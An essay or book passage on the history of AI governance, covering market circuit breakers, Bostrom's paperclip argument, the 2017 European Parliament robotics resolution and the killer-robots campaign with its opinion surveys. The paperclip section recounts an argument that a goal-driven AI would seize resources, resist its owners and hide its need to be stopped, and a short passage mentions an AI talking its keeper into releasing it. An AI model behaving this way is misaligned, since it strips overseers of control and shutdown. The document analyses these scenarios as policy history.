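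The percentage thresholds for halting trading failed differently on 6 May 2010, in what became known as the flash crash. According to regulators, an investment firm's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It was instructed to keep its sales at 9 per cent of recent trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-speed traders began rapidly trading the contracts among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster into a falling market. It followed its instructions literally, in the way Wiener had described. The Dow fell about 9 per cent below the previous day's close, just short of the 10 per cent threshold, and after 2.30 p.m. even a 10 per cent fall would not have triggered a halt.

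A smaller automatic safeguard did work. At 2.45 p.m. the Chicago exchange's system paused trading in the futures for five seconds. The price stopped falling and then recovered. The pause gave other programs time to place buy orders, though it was too short for a person to understand what was happening.

Regulators lowered the thresholds for the whole market and introduced limits for individual shares. Trades in most large companies' shares must stay within 5 per cent of the average price over the previous five minutes, with wider limits for smaller companies and at certain times of day. If the price is stuck at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

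The market-wide halts had their first real test in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. On four days the S&P 500 fell by 7 per cent, triggering a 15-minute halt in trading each time. The index ended those days down 7.6, 9.5, 12.0 and 5.2 per cent. The exchanges' own review found that the halts had worked as intended, and that traders had not rushed to sell as the threshold approached. These findings show that the pauses were orderly, but not that they prevented larger falls, since no one could observe the same days without them.

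China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5 per cent and for the rest of the day if it fell 7 per cent. Because the two thresholds were close, investors who had sat through the first halt hurried to sell before the second, a rush economists call the magnet effect. On 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the rule that night, after four trading days. Hui Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in a mathematical model that a circuit breaker can make prices more volatile as they near the threshold, even when everyone behaves rationally. Halts in individual shares can also interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015 American exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times, mostly in funds that hold baskets of shares, and the pauses made it harder to work out what the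 funds were worth.

A trading halt also responds only to the danger it was designed to measure. On 1 August 2012 a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The overall market barely moved, so the market-wide circuit breaker did not trip. Before trading opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Regulators fined the firm for lacking automatic controls that would have blocked the orders.

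Markets are unusually easy to stop, because investors lose some time and convenience but keep their shares. Article 14 calls for a halt "in a safe state", which is possible for a stock exchange but not for an airliner over the Atlantic. When flight 447's autopilot switched itself off, it returned control to people, as a circuit breaker does, but the two pilots had less than five minutes to understand why.

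## The first AI governance proposals and the stories they used, 2000 to 2018

Rules on credit scores, cockpits and stock markets dealt with machines that people already used. From 2000, a small number of computer scientists and philosophers tried to interest the public, and later governments, in the danger from machines that nobody had built. They had no accidents to investigate, so they relied on arguments, which they often put into stories.

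### Bill Joy and the case for giving up research

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in Wired magazine called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things from atoms and molecules). Nuclear weapons take rare materials and a large industry to make, but Joy thought small groups could misuse the new technologies with little more than knowledge. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, the products of these technologies might also copy themselves, so any that escaped would become harder to round up as they multiplied.

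Joy's fear of robots started with human dependence on machines. He quoted a passage from a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil in which people let machines make more and more decisions, because machines decide better than they do, until switching them off "would amount to suicide". Joy learned only after reading the passage that its writer was Theodore Kaczynski, who had killed three people with home-made bombs. He condemned Kaczynski but thought the argument needed an answer. Butler had ended his letter of 1863 with much the same argument.

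Joy proposed "relinquishment", meaning that scientists would stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the American decision in 1969 to abandon biological weapons as a precedent, and he wanted inspections and an oath for scientists. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that the developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead.

Kurzweil assumed what he needed to prove when he used the word "inevitable", since the United States did give up its biological weapons. But the precedent also shows how hard it is to verify relinquishment. The Soviet Union signed the treaty against such weapons in 1972 and secretly enlarged its programme. Inspectors would find it even harder to tell forbidden robotics research from ordinary computing.

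Congress did not relinquish any technology, but a 2003 law that funded nanotechnology ordered a study of responsible development. The study was to cover self-replicating machines and the use of nanotechnology to develop AI. These topics resemble Joy's concerns, but other people had raised the same worries. It was journalists who added the references to films. In a New Jersey newspaper article, Dixon (2000, *Manifest Technology*) put Joy's warning under the heading "Star Trek or Terminator?"

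Over the next few years, people who discussed AI online also developed a modern version of the hidden mechanism. In this version, an AI's makers confine it to a sealed computer, but it persuades its keeper, through conversation alone, to let it out.

### The panel that set out to calm people down

The AI profession first examined such fears in 2008 and 2009. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on the field's long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants. They met at Asilomar, on the California coast, where biologists had debated the risks of DNA research in 1975.

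Films helped bring about the AAAI panel. Its terms of reference, in AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs*, mention Asimov's laws and popular movies about "the loss of control of intelligent machines", and give the anxieties of the public and scientists as a reason for the study. This is stronger evidence of influence than a passing citation, because the people who ordered the study were explaining their reasons for it.

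One group on the panel looked at the near term, another at speculative long-term outcomes, and a third at law and ethics. The stories did not determine the panel's conclusions. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported overall scepticism about large-scale loss of control and about an intelligence explosion, the runaway improvement that Good had predicted. The panel suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were, and saw value in more research on checking how complex systems would behave.

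The panel's experts were the obvious people to ask about AI's dangers, but they also had an interest in the answer. Bart Selman, the panel's other chair, recalls in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that the warnings came from outside the field and struck the participants as too alarmist. Five years later many researchers felt differently. Selman's main explanation was that machine perception had finally begun to work. If he is right, technical progress did more to change their minds than any book or film.

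In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traces the long-running Stanford University study of that name back to the 2008 panel.

### The sparrows and the owl

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in 2014, when opinion among researchers was already shifting. The book is mostly dense argument, but it opens with a fable that Bostrom leaves unfinished. Some sparrows, tired from building nests, decide that an owl could help with the work and guard them from the cat, so they set off to find an owl's egg. When one sparrow asks whether they should first work out how to tame an owl, the others reply that finding an egg is hard enough and taming can wait. Two or three birds stay behind to study the problem, and soon notice how difficult it is without an owl to practise on.

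He meant the fable to show that the order of work matters. If the owl will be too strong to cage once it has grown, the sparrows need a way to control it before it hatches. The fable supports this conclusion if its assumptions hold, but it gives no evidence for them. Readers already know that owls are dangerous to small birds, whereas AI systems are not descended from predators. The sparrows also go from no owl at all to a full-grown one, while engineers can study weaker systems first. The birds left behind still face a real difficulty, because a method that works on a small owl may fail on a large one, and nobody can safely test it on the large one.

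### The paperclip factory

In Bostrom's other famous example, someone tells a very capable AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns the Earth, and then more and more of the universe, into paperclips. This example, which he had used since 2003, has no predator.

Bostrom meant the paperclip example to answer two reassuring assumptions. The first is that a very intelligent machine would realize that making paperclips was not worth the harm. Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. The machine could understand that people found its goal silly, but that would give it no reason to stop unless it already cared what people wanted.

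Bostrom also argued that a harmless goal doesn't guarantee harmless conduct, because the same means serve many different goals. Extra materials and energy usually help a machine achieve its goal, whatever that is, and being switched off stops it from pursuing the goal at all. A machine built only to make paperclips would therefore have a reason to gather resources and resist its owners.

Setting a limit on a machine's goal helps less than one might expect. Suppose a machine is told to make exactly a million paperclips and, after counting them, calculates a 99.99 per cent probability that the total is right. If filling the order is its only goal, it will use whatever resources it can to raise that probability to 99.999 per cent, so it keeps building better counting equipment. The problem is that it has no other goal, and a machine that also gave weight to the resources it used or to people's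 objections would stop much sooner.

The example answers the two comforting thoughts, but it does not show that anyone is likely to build a machine with one overriding goal, or that such a machine would gain power faster than people could respond. Those claims need separate evidence, and Bostrom addressed them in separate chapters.

The paperclip factory is close to Wiener's bottle factory, whose owner could stop the machines on any day but did not know that he should. Bostrom's machine, however, has a reason to keep its owner from finding out that he should stop it, or from reaching the switch. It begins as a literal-minded servant and, without hating anyone, ends up behaving like a rebellious machine.

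### Terminators, demons and what to do about them

People who worked on AI risk wanted the public to notice how stories about uncontrollable machines begin, but the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation founded in 2014, found that journalists preferred the endings. Emilia Javorsky, who directs one of its programmes, told Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that at first "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". She objected that AI systems are not malevolent.

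In October 2014 Elon Musk, the campaigners' best-known ally, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with AI "we are summoning the demon". He compared AI developers to the man in stories who is sure that his pentagram and holy water will control the demon. The metaphor implies that AI is malevolent. Chess's *A Demon in a Box?* sets the remark beside Bostrom's comparison of making AI to "creating a genie", which stressed the importance of giving the right commands. Chess also points to the power of the companies that own the box, which listeners may overlook if they focus on the demon.

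Musk's remedies did not match his comparison of AI to a demon. In the same answer, he asked for some regulatory oversight. Three months later he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and the institute awarded grants to 37 projects in 2015. That December he helped found OpenAI, a company that set out to build AI.

Replacing the monster story with the servant story changed what most of these people asked for. Joy had wanted scientists to stop, while Bostrom and his allies wanted them to work on control, by giving machines better goals and finding ways to confine them or shut them down. In 2016 researchers at Google DeepMind and Oxford published a mathematical study of how to keep a learning system from learning to avoid interruption, a problem that ordinary machines do not have.

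The new image was only part of the reason for the change, which also suited the people who had to be persuaded. Joy had asked researchers to give up part of their field, and few did. A campaign that offered them interesting problems and grants was much more likely to succeed. The argument behind the paperclip example could also support stricter measures. If nobody knows how to give a powerful machine a safe goal, the example is a reason not to build one yet, which is close to Joy's position.

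### Frankenstein's monster goes through committee

The European Parliament's resolution of February 2017 is the best place to test whether a story changed an official text, because its drafts survive. Mady Delvaux, a Socialist from Luxembourg, led the work, and the recital about Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the golem and Čapek's robot was already the first in her *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016). The recital is mild. It mentions that people have "fantasised" about intelligent machines but gives no warning, and one of its stories ends happily, with Pygmalion marrying the statue that comes to life.

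Eight recitals later, Delvaux warned that AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades in a way that could challenge humanity's capacity "to control its own creation" and even to survive.

Members tried to change both passages. The European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016) collects 132 proposed changes. A Greek member and a group of three liberals, including the future Estonian prime minister Kaja Kallas, wanted to delete the reference to monsters. A Bulgarian member wanted to keep it and add that people had also "feared" such machines. The three liberals also wanted to delete the warning about control. Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed keeping only the statement that AI could surpass human intellect, and Delvaux herself proposed changing the timing of the danger from "a few decades" to the long term.

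By the time Delvaux's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) left the committee in January, the members had removed the explicit warning about losing control but left the literary reference to monsters unchanged. The one remaining sentence combined Voss's cut with Delvaux's later date, and the final resolution kept it. The members' choice suggests that most of them regarded the literary reference as harmless.

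The demand for human control over intelligent machines "at all times" was missing from Delvaux's first draft but had appeared by January. The paragraph containing it opens with a request that robots complement people and not replace them, much as a group of Italian members had proposed in the autumn. Neither their proposal nor another amendment, for human control over automated decisions about people, mentioned a monster. The Parliament adopted the latter as a recital, and the concern behind it goes back to the databank debates.

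The legends may also have influenced the clause less directly. The committee had commissioned a study, *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016), from the French legal scholar Nathalie Nevejans. She argued that Westerners had learned from the golem and later tales to fear their own creations, and that recent warnings by Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking had revived the fear "not without justification". She also cited Joy's essay. To ease the fear, she suggested a system for keeping control over robots. Members may have taken the clause from her, but nothing in the drafts shows that they did. The monsters were cited in a document, but there is little evidence that they had any larger effect.

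Nevejans's account of the fear has weak points. She contrasts the West with Japan, where the comic-book robot Astro Boy made people fond of robots, and then uses this contrast to explain why South Korea legislated early. According to a University of Oxford commentary (2017), she used such cultural ideas to justify a specifically European approach. She also told lawmakers to resist science fiction, yet repeated Butler's plot when she warned that conscious robots might wipe out humanity through natural selection.

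### Asimov's laws for engineers

The resolution also cites Asimov, more as a legal authority than for literary effect. According to one recital, the people who design, make and operate robots should treat his laws as directed at them, because the laws cannot be converted into machine code. Delvaux's draft had limited this rule to the time before robots became self-aware, "if ever". Members dropped that condition and added a reference to robots that learn.

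Nevejans called the recital a misreading. She was right that Asimov wrote the laws for robots and kept them vague so that they would fail in interesting ways. Applying the laws to engineers does not fix them, because no engineer could avoid ever letting a human come to harm "through inaction". It is hard to find anything that the Parliament asked for because of Asimov. The attached code of conduct does tell engineers that robots should not harm people, but it takes that principle from medicine's "first, do no harm".

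### Electronic persons

The practical proposals were mostly about who pays when a robot hurts someone. European law already let victims claim from a manufacturer if they could prove a defect. Members worried about a robot that learned from its surroundings and then caused damage that nobody had programmed or foreseen. They asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance, as for cars, and a fund to cover uninsured damage. They also wanted a register of advanced robots, a "black box" in each one to record its decisions, and perhaps a European agency. Under the model licences, designers were to build in "kill switches".

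The last of the six options drew most of the attention. It proposed a legal status, in the long run, for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. A company can similarly own money and pay compensation without being human. A victim might use a robot's registration number to find a fund in its name, and people who had paid into the fund might have limited liability. Delvaux's draft had gone further and referred to the robot's "specific rights".

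Nevejans objected that a robot, unlike a company, has no people behind it to act in its name, and that if it did, the new status would be pointless. Insurance and a fund would pay victims without it. Her practical point is strong, and a manufacturer might also put too little in the fund, leaving the victim with a claim against an empty account. She also claimed that supporters of the idea took a fanciful view of robots from novels and films, but a resemblance to fiction does not show that the idea came from it. Legal scholars had discussed personhood for AI since at least 1992, and the draft did not make personhood depend on consciousness. The National Law Review traces the resolution to reports by Robolaw, a research project on the law of robotics.

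The Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) gives the vote as 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, while the European Parliament's own summary gives it as 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. The majority removed Delvaux's concerns about jobs, including her draft's serious look at a basic income. SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017), written by lawyers, joked that one could not tell whether the nineteenth or the twenty-first century had inspired the legislators. It argued that the more urgent question was what safety standards a robot should meet before sale.

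The Commission could refuse the Parliament's requests if it gave reasons. In May 2017 it announced work on product liability and safety, insurance for autonomous cars, and research funding. It never proposed electronic persons. In *AI no longer a thing of the future*, the EPP Group, the Parliament's largest party group, had already promised that robots would not have the same legal personality as people. In April 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter that opposed electronic personhood and blamed the idea partly on science fiction. One signatory objected on the RENFORCE Blog (2018) that the resolution defined an autonomous robot as one that takes decisions independently, but did not explain how anybody could tell that a computer was taking a decision.

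In 2020 the Parliament itself agreed that AI systems did not need legal personality. The EU later rewrote its product liability law to cover software. The new law applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and keeps manufacturers liable, as Nevejans had wanted.

### Washington, Asilomar and London

The Obama administration addressed the subject in October 2016, four months before the Parliament voted. Its report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, describes an intelligence explosion that ends with humans losing control of their destiny, notes that science fiction has long told this story, and adds that some industry leaders had recently stoked the fear. The officials concluded that long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". They reasoned that the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified, namely deal with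 present risks and fund research on later ones. Their examples of safety problems included a cleaning robot that, like a literal-minded servant, knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had sent the White House its views. Its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) still called the result very promising, because the officials had acknowledged the debate and recommended long-term research. The officials' reasoning holds only while the right policies are the same whether or not the fears are justified. Once a company is close to building a dangerous system, people who believe the fears will want to delay it, and others will see no reason to. President Obama suggested dealing with that problem when it arose, joking in an interview with Wired that month that "you just have to have somebody close to the power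 cord". Turing had offered the same remedy, switching off the power, in 1951, and Wiener had criticised it. Stories reach the grade of citation here too, because the officials mentioned science fiction, although they did so to set it aside.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought researchers, executives and scholars to Asilomar and asked them to vote on a list of principles. It published the 23 that at least 90 per cent of the voters supported. They include aligning AI systems with human values, letting people choose whether to delegate decisions, and placing strict controls on systems that improve themselves. None of the principles mentions a story. The rule on self-improving systems resembles Good's intelligence explosion, which he proposed as an argument before fiction used it, so there is little reason to trace the rule to a novel or film. The principles had no enforcement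 mechanism, although California's legislature endorsed them in 2018.

A British House of Lords committee treated popular stories about AI as a problem in its April 2018 report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* The committee wrote that popular culture would lead a non-specialist to picture a humanoid robot, "with or without murderous intentions". Researchers had told the committee that Hollywood and sensational reporting gave the public too dark a view of AI and distracted people from present problems. The committee wanted AI systems to be intelligible, people's data to be safe and the law on liability to be clear.

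The Lords also proposed five principles, the last of which was that nobody should ever give AI the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". It sounds like Asimov's first law, rewritten for the people who make the robots, as the European Parliament had recommended a year earlier. The resemblance doesn't show that Asimov influenced the principle, because debates about autonomous weapons and online deception are an obvious practical source. The Lords' complaint about Hollywood is better evidence that stories influenced the report. Witnesses' worries about films led the committee to discuss how the public learns about AI, so the influence came partly through people who wanted to correct the stories.

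### Dafoe's agenda

In August 2018 Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Oxford, published *AI Governance*, a research agenda that helped define the field. He divided the agenda into the technology, the politics around it and the institutions an ideal world would have. He shared Bostrom's concern that people might build very powerful systems whose aims did not match human values, but he also considered other catastrophes. AI might help a dictatorship last indefinitely or push great powers into war, and competition might gradually force everyone to give up things they valued to keep up.

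Dafoe argued from arms races, nuclear strategy and economics, and his agenda owes less to stories than the other proposals do. The danger he saw in competition resembles the one in Butler's *Erewhon*, but he recognized it by studying how military and economic rivalry drives the adoption of technology. In his scenario, the danger remains even if a machine follows its instructions perfectly, so better instructions and an off switch would not be enough. Governments and companies would also need agreements that let each of them slow down without losing to the others.

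## The campaign against killer robots and the measured influence of fiction, from 2012

Campaigners had been asking governments for an agreement on autonomous weapons for nearly six years when Dafoe called for agreements that would let rivals slow down together. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*, a report subtitled "The Case against Killer Robots". Critics soon accused the campaigners of using Hollywood films to frighten people. Several researchers have since tested whether films and frightening labels change opinion, which nobody did for the "giant brains" of 1946.

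### What the campaigners wanted to ban

Human Rights Watch sorted weapons by a person's role in the control loop. A person in the loop gives the command to fire. A person on the loop supervises a weapon that picks and attacks targets by itself, and can override it. When the person is out of the loop, the weapon operates without any human involvement. The organisation wanted a treaty against this last group, in which it also included supervised weapons if the supervisor had too little chance to intervene for the override to work in practice.

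Its case was based on the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to hold back if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military gain. Human Rights Watch doubted that a machine could do either, because these tasks require reading people's intentions and weighing civilian harm against military gain. It also feared that nobody would be held responsible for an unlawful killing if the commander had not foreseen it and the programmer had not intended it.

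Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued against the campaign's position for years. He argues that a robot does not fear for its life, so it can wait until it is sure of a target, and that it does not take revenge for a dead friend. If robots came to kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. This is a serious objection to the first half of the campaign's case, but it depends on how good the machines become and does not settle who is responsible for the deaths that still occur.

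The campaign's central demand is "meaningful human control", a phrase from Article 36, a British group that works on weapons and humanitarian law. The group later explained that this requires a weapon that behaves predictably and a user who has accurate information about the weapon and its surroundings, has time to intervene, and is accountable for the result. The word "meaningful" is meant to rule out the token approval that the word "sole" in the French law of 1978 could permit. An officer who approves each target after a second's glance at a screen takes part in the decision but has little control over it. The phrase does not specify how much control is enough, so governments can still disagree about that.

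Two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, the US Defense Department issued a directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That wording does not require a person to choose each target. With only two days between them, the report can hardly have prompted the directive.

Campaigners describe a weapon that carries out its orders but mistakes a farmer with a hoe for a man with a rifle, much as the Uber car in Tempe failed to recognise a pedestrian. Their legal argument is about this kind of error, although the name "killer robots" suggests a machine that rebels.

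### How the campaign got its name

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, interviewed leading advocates and observed the campaign's main events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). She had already described the campaign's tactics in *The SkyNet factor* (2014), an article for Good Authority, a website where political scientists explain their research.

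By her account, science fiction held the campaign back before it helped. Journalists were illustrating stories about military robots with the Terminator as early as 2007. Scientists who worried about the weapons formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009 and asked established disarmament groups for help. The groups turned them down because they thought that, given the hype, people would dismiss the subject as science fiction or accuse them of whipping up fear. The groups did not launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots until April 2013, about six years after scientists first raised the alarm.

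This testimony comes from the people who made the decision, and it describes an influence that critics of the campaign overlooked. Films made the subject embarrassing to professionals who needed to be taken seriously. There may have been other reasons too, since it is hard to organise a campaign against weapons that armies do not yet have.

Once they had decided to go ahead, the campaigners expected mockery whatever they did, so they adopted the name "killer robots" themselves. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of earlier disarmament campaigns, explained the tactic with a line from *Game of Thrones*: "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor". He thought it best to mention science fiction at the start and then drop it. The campaign's mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham, and its logo showed gears and crosshairs, not a metal skull.

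The campaigners used "killer robots" in press releases, a term everyone understood. With governments and military lawyers, they spoke of "fully autonomous weapons" and proportionality. When experts and delegates from 87 countries met at the UN in Geneva in May 2014, Carpenter heard no campaigner mention RoboCop or the Terminator during the debate. The people who did mention them were sceptical of the campaign. Nils Melzer, a legal expert, opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be objective instead of "demonizing" the weapons.

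The campaigners sometimes referred to films themselves. In February 2014, the month a remake of *RoboCop* reached cinemas, the campaign's coordinator, Mary Wareham, published a post on its website titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". In May she published an article for Human Rights Watch titled "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". She also said that the campaign had told journalists from its first press release that it was not talking about the Terminator.

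In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, Carpenter suggested that jokes about science fiction eased tension among specialists by letting people who disagreed about matters of life and death laugh together and feel part of the same group. She attributed most of the science fiction references to journalists and independent bloggers.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

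The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on a treaty. In August of that year, he and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called the convention's November conference "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. In early September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. In October, outside the convention, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution on the weapons, according to the campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

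The November conference nevertheless ended without a decision to negotiate a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed talks on a binding protocol, and the campaign counted 98 states that supported such an instrument or were open to it. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft's wording changed on the last night. Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to those words. By half past three, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

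Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and parts of his account come from informal conversations, but news agencies reported the same outcome. Government experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but admitted that one could see the glass as half empty. Activists say that armed drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in some conflicts, though not widely.

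Governments disagree mainly over whether existing law is enough. Russia says that the laws of war already cover these weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary standards. Most other participants reply that nobody wrote those laws with automated targeting in mind. Russia is right that the laws forbid a commander to launch an indiscriminate attack with any weapon, but they depend on someone being able to judge an attack when it takes place. A new protocol could settle how long a weapon may search for targets before that judgement is out of date, which existing law does not.

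### Testing the name and the films

Some critics blame Hollywood for public fear of these weapons. Two political scientists, J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave, had suggested that fiction could have such an effect by supplying "synthetic experiences", which train people to think about politics almost as real events do.

Young and Carpenter tested the claim in a study published in 2018 and summarised on Good Authority. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Some respondents read about "killer robots" and others about autonomous weapons. Half said which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included some about murderous machines, then gave their opinion of the weapons. The other half gave their opinion first. If the label frightens people, those who read it should be more opposed to the weapons. If films frighten people and a reminder brings the fear back,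 those who answered the film questions first should also be more opposed.

Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Carpenter had reported the same result in 2014 from a May 2013 national survey with the same design, so the two reports may use the same responses. The campaign's name also made no difference to support for a ban, though Carpenter thought it affected media coverage of the subject.

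This result does not rule out a small effect. With 500 people in each group and opinion split about evenly, the gap between groups has to exceed roughly six percentage points before researchers can confidently rule out chance. The experiment would probably have missed a three-point shift in opinion caused by the reminder, but detected a ten-point one. It is therefore evidence against the idea that a frightening label produces most of the opposition.

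The comparison can't show that the public would feel the same if the films had never existed. The first *Terminator* came out in 1984, and people in both groups had lived with it for decades. If years of such films had made everyone a little more nervous, the effect would be the same in both groups, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

Young and Carpenter also asked people to explain their views, and few mentioned science fiction. More raised moral and practical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill. In the 2013 survey, most opponents gave moral reasons, such as the need for human judgement and for somebody to answer for mistakes. These reasons are close to the campaign's own arguments. But people often don't know where they picked up an idea, so their not mentioning films is weak evidence that films didn't influence them.

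### The science fiction fans

People who had seen a lot of science fiction did respond. They were more opposed to autonomous weapons than others, and even more opposed if they had answered the film questions first.

The films did not necessarily turn fans against the weapons. Young and Carpenter decided at random who got the reminder, but they could not decide at random who had spent years watching science fiction. Someone who already distrusts powerful machines may enjoy stories about machines going wrong. Fans may also differ from other people in age, politics or knowledge of technology, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured.

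The stronger reaction after a reminder is better evidence, because the reminder was randomly assigned. It suggests that thinking about the films can strengthen a fan's answer for the next few minutes, but it doesn't show where the fan's opinion came from. The reaction also appeared only among the most devoted viewers, a small part of the sample, so a few unusual people could have changed the result.

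A direct test would randomly assign people to watch either several such films or films of another kind, then ask their opinion weeks later. Even that would measure only the effect of a few evenings of viewing, which could be weakened by everything the volunteers had already seen.

Arguments about military need seem to change opinion more easily than reminders of films do. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found that support for autonomous weapons rose when he described them as more necessary, as he recounts in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), on the blog Duck of Minerva. A critic on the same blog objected that his scenarios all favoured the weapons and that he had not tried one in which they slaughtered civilians.

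The objection is fair if the aim is to measure what Americans think now, but Horowitz's method is more useful for predicting what they would think during an arms race, when their government would be telling them the weapons were necessary.

### Hopes, fears and what people say influenced them

Other researchers have looked beyond weapons. In 2019 Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal published a survey of 1,078 people chosen to represent the British population. They summarised each of eight common stories about AI in one sentence and asked people how they felt about them. Four were hopes, such as longer life and freedom from work, and four were fears, such as machines becoming more powerful than people.

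Only two of the eight stories, about an easier life and a longer one, produced more excitement than concern. Two of the stories classed as hopes, about smarter weapons and AI as a perfect friend, worried more people than they excited, which suggests that the public did not simply absorb the mood of each story. About a quarter of the respondents thought AI meant robots, which seems to reflect the influence of films. But Cave and his colleagues measured reactions to descriptions and did not vary how much fiction people saw, so the survey could not isolate fiction's effect.

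Karim Nader and colleagues addressed the question more directly in 2022, using focus groups and an online survey of Americans. They found a statistically significant relationship between people's beliefs about AI in entertainment and their beliefs about real AI. Those who thought films showed AI realistically were more likely to picture it as an emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot than as something that takes jobs or watches people. Most respondents were nevertheless optimistic about AI.

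The relationship could run in either direction, since a person who already believes that robots may destroy the world will naturally find a film about it realistic. The finding about which dangers come to mind is more useful because it fits Entman's account of framing. Someone who is thinking about an apocalyptic robot may think less about the dangers of credit scoring.

Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, asked people directly whether stories had influenced them. They adapted four of the British stories to weapons. In December 2022 and January 2023, the polling company YouGov surveyed 508 people in France, 510 in India, 508 in Japan and 511 in the United States. In all four countries, more people said they had been influenced by the story in which AI provides better weapons that can attack or protect than by any other.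 The story of a machine uprising came second everywhere except Japan.

In India, 57 per cent of respondents said that popular culture had influenced their thinking about whether to regulate such weapons, as did 51 per cent in the United States. In Japan, 51 per cent were unsure. These figures are hard to reconcile with Young and Carpenter's result without considering what each study measured. Bode and colleagues recorded what people believed had influenced their thinking and did not set out to establish causes. They acknowledge that some of their questions demanded a lot of introspection. Respondents could also say yes either because a film made regulation seem urgent or because it made the whole subject seem silly.

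The open-ended answers show how much national circumstances matter. More than a quarter of the Indians named works of popular culture, mostly films such as *Robot* and *Ra.One*, and some were excited about what AI could do for their army. Several Japanese respondents wrote that they opposed war of any kind, and most of those who assessed AI weapons viewed them negatively. Nevejans had told the European Parliament that Astro Boy made the Japanese fond of robots, but if that was true, their fondness did not extend to armed ones. Polls that the campaign commissioned found a similar pattern. In 2020, 56 per cent of Indians supported autonomous weapons, while about 59 per cent of Japanese and 55 per cent of Americans opposed them.

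### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a different complaint, that warnings of human extinction distract people from harm AI is doing now. This is part of the broader claim that fear of superintelligence distorts policy. In three experiments, published in 2025, they showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described present problems such as bias, or promised benefits. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, which kept them from choosing afterwards whichever comparison looked best.

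Reading headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. People were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

The large number of participants makes this the strongest of the studies on its own question. It shows that a frightening account of AI can change opinion, at least for the duration of a survey. It also shows that a person can worry about two things at once, since a new worry doesn't have to replace an old one. But parliamentary committees have limited time for hearings and regulators have limited budgets, so one danger could still displace another on their agendas even if every voter cared about both.

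### From the public to the officials

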